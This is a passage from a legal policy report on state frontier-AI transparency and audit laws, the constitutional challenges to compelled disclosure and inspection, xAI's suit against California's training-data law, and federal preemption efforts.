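| Attorney general in a lawsuit | The whole report, through discovery | Ask the judge to order its release to the state |

The Illinois auditor reads the engineer's note but may still conclude that the developer substantially complied, because the recorded score was below the limit. The note would count against the developer only if the framework required staff to finish every attempt. An IVO would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, so it would have good reason to interview the engineer and ask for the five attempts to be rerun with a full budget.

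The FOIA reporter has a reasonable chance of getting the note. It contains neither the training method, which CAISI could withhold as a trade secret, nor the attack code, which CAISI would look for a security ground to withhold. The agency would probably have to argue that releasing the note would harm the developer commercially, and a judge could read the note and reject that argument.

The engineer can send the note to the Illinois attorney general without waiting for any of these people. The attorney general could argue that the statement in the release report was misleading because the company knew the test was incomplete. The company might reply that it reported the recorded score in good faith. If the state won, it could collect up to $1 million for a first violation, but the company could still keep the test report private. If the note became an exhibit at trial and the judge didn't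 seal it, anyone could read it.

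## Constitutional and federal limits on compelled disclosure and inspection

A developer can challenge a duty to publish a report in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and a duty to open its files to an auditor under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It can also challenge either duty under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, because a trade secret is a kind of property.

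The Illinois audit duty combines inspection and disclosure, since the developer must show the auditor its files and then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. No court has ruled on that duty, so any prediction must rely on cases about other businesses, such as hotels and pesticide makers. OpenAI is unlikely to bring the first challenge because it endorsed the law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. xAI, which is already fighting a disclosure law in California, is a more likely challenger.

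### Compelled publication and free speech

It is settled that a state regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish facts about its products. Courts disagree about how strictly to review such laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

| Test | What it covers | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
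| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

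The most lenient test for compelled disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, though they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs, because a business has little constitutional interest in leaving facts out of its advertising.

Companies can avoid that test by showing that the required statement is controversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made pregnancy centers tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, later upheld a notice about cell phone radiation but rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.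 Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a developer could compare a required risk statement to the glyphosate warnings.

A company can also argue that the statement isn't commercial speech. X Corp. won on that argument in the Ninth Circuit in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, racism, disinformation and similar content. A lower court allowed this under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit held that a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a disputed political subject, which has little to do with selling anything. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports, but suggested that a state could require a company to disclose the moderation policies it already had.

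Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a California law that made online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. Businesses had to give these assessments to the attorney general on request, but the law kept them from the public. A state therefore can't avoid the First Amendment just by promising confidentiality. This could matter for the summaries of internal-use risk that all three frontier laws require.

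Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where these rulings are persuasive but not binding. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit stopped Illinois from requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit, because the label expressed an opinion.

A developer could cite all of these cases against the audit report, arguing that the state is forcing it to publish an outsider's opinion of how well it manages a danger it may consider exaggerated. It could also cite *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped California from making a utility send a consumer group's newsletter with its bills.

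Illinois would reply that most of the report is factual, such as whether staff ran the test that the framework required. Banks and hospitals can use that information when choosing a model, which ties it to a sale. Public companies already publish auditors' opinions of their accounts, and a developer that disagrees with its auditor can publish a response. The audit also concerns the company's own product and conduct, while X's reports concerned its views on other people's posts.

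A court would probably accept this for findings about compliance. The auditor's assessment of whether senior safety staff are "empowered" is more open to challenge, because two competent auditors might disagree. Requiring a developer to disclose its own risk assessments is also harder to defend than requiring it to disclose its framework. The framework mostly describes policies, but an assessment may require the developer to say how dangerous its product is.

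### The challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test of these rules on an AI transparency law involves California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information.

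xAI sued three days before the law took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In its request for an injunction, the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it builds its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might check whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' opinions by exposing supposedly biased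 data. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law was meant to control what models say.

He then chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, although he was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. The Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, and AB 2013 isn't about advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he didn't yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but hadn't shown that it was likely to.

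xAI also called the law too vague to follow, partly because it doesn't define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI had used the word in its own complaint without difficulty. A developer might make the same objection to New York's demand that frameworks describe safety practices "in detail", or to the Illinois auditor's right to "reasonably necessary" materials. Bernal's ruling suggests that an imprecise phrase can survive if a list of required contents makes its meaning clearer. New York has such a list of topics. Illinois names only one example of what an auditor may see, the unredacted versions of published documents.

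At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed skeptical of xAI's appeal against AB 2013, California's AI disclosure law. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. No ruling had appeared by early December, and AB 2013 remains in force. If California wins the appeal, xAI will be denied a preliminary injunction but could still win the case later with more evidence.

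Others are watching the case for its effect on other AI laws. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief arguing that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a ruling for xAI could nullify other transparency laws. California's SB 53 could well be nullified if the court held that training-data summaries aren't commercial speech, because the safety frameworks SB 53 requires are even less closely connected to a purchase. A ruling for California would give SB 53 only limited protection, since a list of data sources is more plainly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

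### Whether an audit is a search

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that made them show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked arrest on the spot, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

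The Court didn't object to the duty to keep the records. It also said police could obtain them with an administrative subpoena, which an owner can contest before complying. The subpoenas that California and Alabama served on OpenAI therefore raise few problems under *Patel*, as long as the company can ask a judge to narrow them.

Business owners in closely regulated industries can't reasonably expect much privacy from inspectors, so officials may inspect their businesses without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, needs warrantless inspections to serve it, and sets clear limits on them. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one doesn't pose a clear and significant risk to the public.

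A state could argue that training frontier models poses that kind of risk. The developer would reply that the industry has little history of close regulation, since its first state safety law took effect in 2026. The developer would probably win that argument today, but its position would weaken after several years of mandatory audits.

Illinois may not need the exception, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and private parties acting for it. Whether a private auditor acts for the state is an open question. The developer's best precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which railroads tested their crews for drugs and alcohol. Federal rules required some of the tests and merely allowed others. The Supreme Court treated both as government searches because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results, but it upheld them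 as reasonable. Illinois likewise requires the audit, prescribes what the report must contain and receives a copy.

A court would probably view the Illinois auditor as a private party rather than a government investigator, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and the state's copy of the report is redacted. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that extensive regulation of private nursing homes didn't turn their decisions about patients into the state's decisions. Federal law has also required public companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s without turning those auditors into government investigators.

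The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations would be more like the railroads in *Skinner*, because the government would license them, receive their unredacted reports and be able to order extra assessments. Some reforms that would make auditors more independent of developers would also tie them more closely to the state. If a public body assigned auditors at random and paid them, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, a developer could argue much more persuasively that the Fourth Amendment applied.

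Even then, the legislature could meet *Patel*'s requirement by letting a judge or another neutral official decide a disputed request before any penalty applied. Illinois already does part of this, because the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty. But a developer would still have to risk a penalty to get a ruling, unless the law suspended penalties during the dispute. Auditors could also go to the judge or official when a developer claims that a file isn't "reasonably necessary".

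### Trade secrets as property

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. The agency planned to use the data to evaluate competitors' applications and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that government disclosure of a trade secret could be a taking of property, depending on what the company reasonably expected when it submitted the secret.

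For part of the 1970s, the pesticide law promised to keep such data secret, so disclosing data Monsanto submitted then could be a taking. Congress changed the law in 1978. Anyone who applied after that knew what the agency might do with the data, so the Court found no taking. Even where disclosure was a taking, Monsanto could seek only compensation and couldn't stop the disclosure.

A state would argue that a developer releasing a model after a disclosure law takes effect is in the same position as Monsanto after 1978. The developer would answer that Monsanto received a government permit in exchange for its data, while an AI company needs no permit to sell a model. The developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't demand part of a farmer's raisin crop in return for letting him sell the rest.

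The Court distinguished *Monsanto* in that case by pointing out that pesticides are dangerous, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack". A state could argue that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon is more like a pesticide. This argument is stronger for test results about the danger than for a training method that reveals nothing about risk.

Lower courts have reached different results on laws that let states publish companies' trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings challenge to an entire Oregon law, which lets the state disclose drug makers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it. A company could still bring a takings claim over a particular secret.

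Confidential inspection is easier to defend because the owner keeps most of the secret's value. Suppose a training method gives a developer a $200 million advantage over its rivals. Publishing it would wipe out nearly all of that advantage. If an auditor reads it on a company laptop under a confidentiality agreement, the developer loses nothing unless the auditor leaks it.

A takings claim against the audit required by the Illinois Act is weak because the Act lets developers redact trade secrets from the published report and forbid auditors to copy or remove materials. A developer would have a stronger claim if a court made it publish a passage that contained a trade secret, but the Act doesn't require such publication.

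A developer might instead object to the auditor's physical presence. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. But the Court added that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings. The Illinois Act also doesn't require a developer to admit anyone to its offices. The developer can insist on on-site review or send the files instead.

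### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid act of Congress can preempt, or override, a state law even if the state law violates nobody's rights. The president can't override state law by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress. These principles are settled, but the Trump administration has tried several ways to limit state AI laws without a new statute.

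In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the order, a state can lose money or face a lawsuit, but its AI law remains valid unless a court rules otherwise.

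The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In August the department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). As of early December, it was not known to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. It still has the means to do so, because in the fall it merged the task force, with its staff and open matters, into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

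If no federal statute conflicts with these laws, the department might argue that the laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. California, New York and Illinois also have a good answer to the argument because their laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike.

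In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law "impliedly" overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this. Courts would decide whether a conflict existed, and one would be hard to find in a law that requires a developer to publish its safety framework or hire an auditor.

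Political pressure has worked faster than either theory. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

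Congress could settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors' June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Section 9 of the July bill covers a narrower subject, and would bar "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the sponsors' summary gives no time limit.

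The word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing laws would survive. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the clause as giving the federal act precedence over new state laws. On that reading, California's law would stand because it is already in force. Illinois would find it harder to argue that its audit duty survives, since it enacted the duty in 2026 but developers don't have to comply until 2028.

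Section 9 would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could probably continue its unfair competition lawsuit against OpenAI even if it could no longer enforce SB 53. It would also preserve laws protecting children and rules on how states buy and use AI.

Trahan's November revision would make the federal act a "floor", so more protective state laws would survive. The president may veto it. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need up to 31 more House votes and 11 more Senate votes.

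A floor would also need a rule for comparing laws that are stronger in different ways. The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor would have wider access than the Illinois auditor but would check compliance with fewer duties. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, a developer might have to satisfy both. If it compared the two audits as a whole and judged the federal one more protective, Illinois could lose its audit, and nobody would have to check the redactions in release reports.
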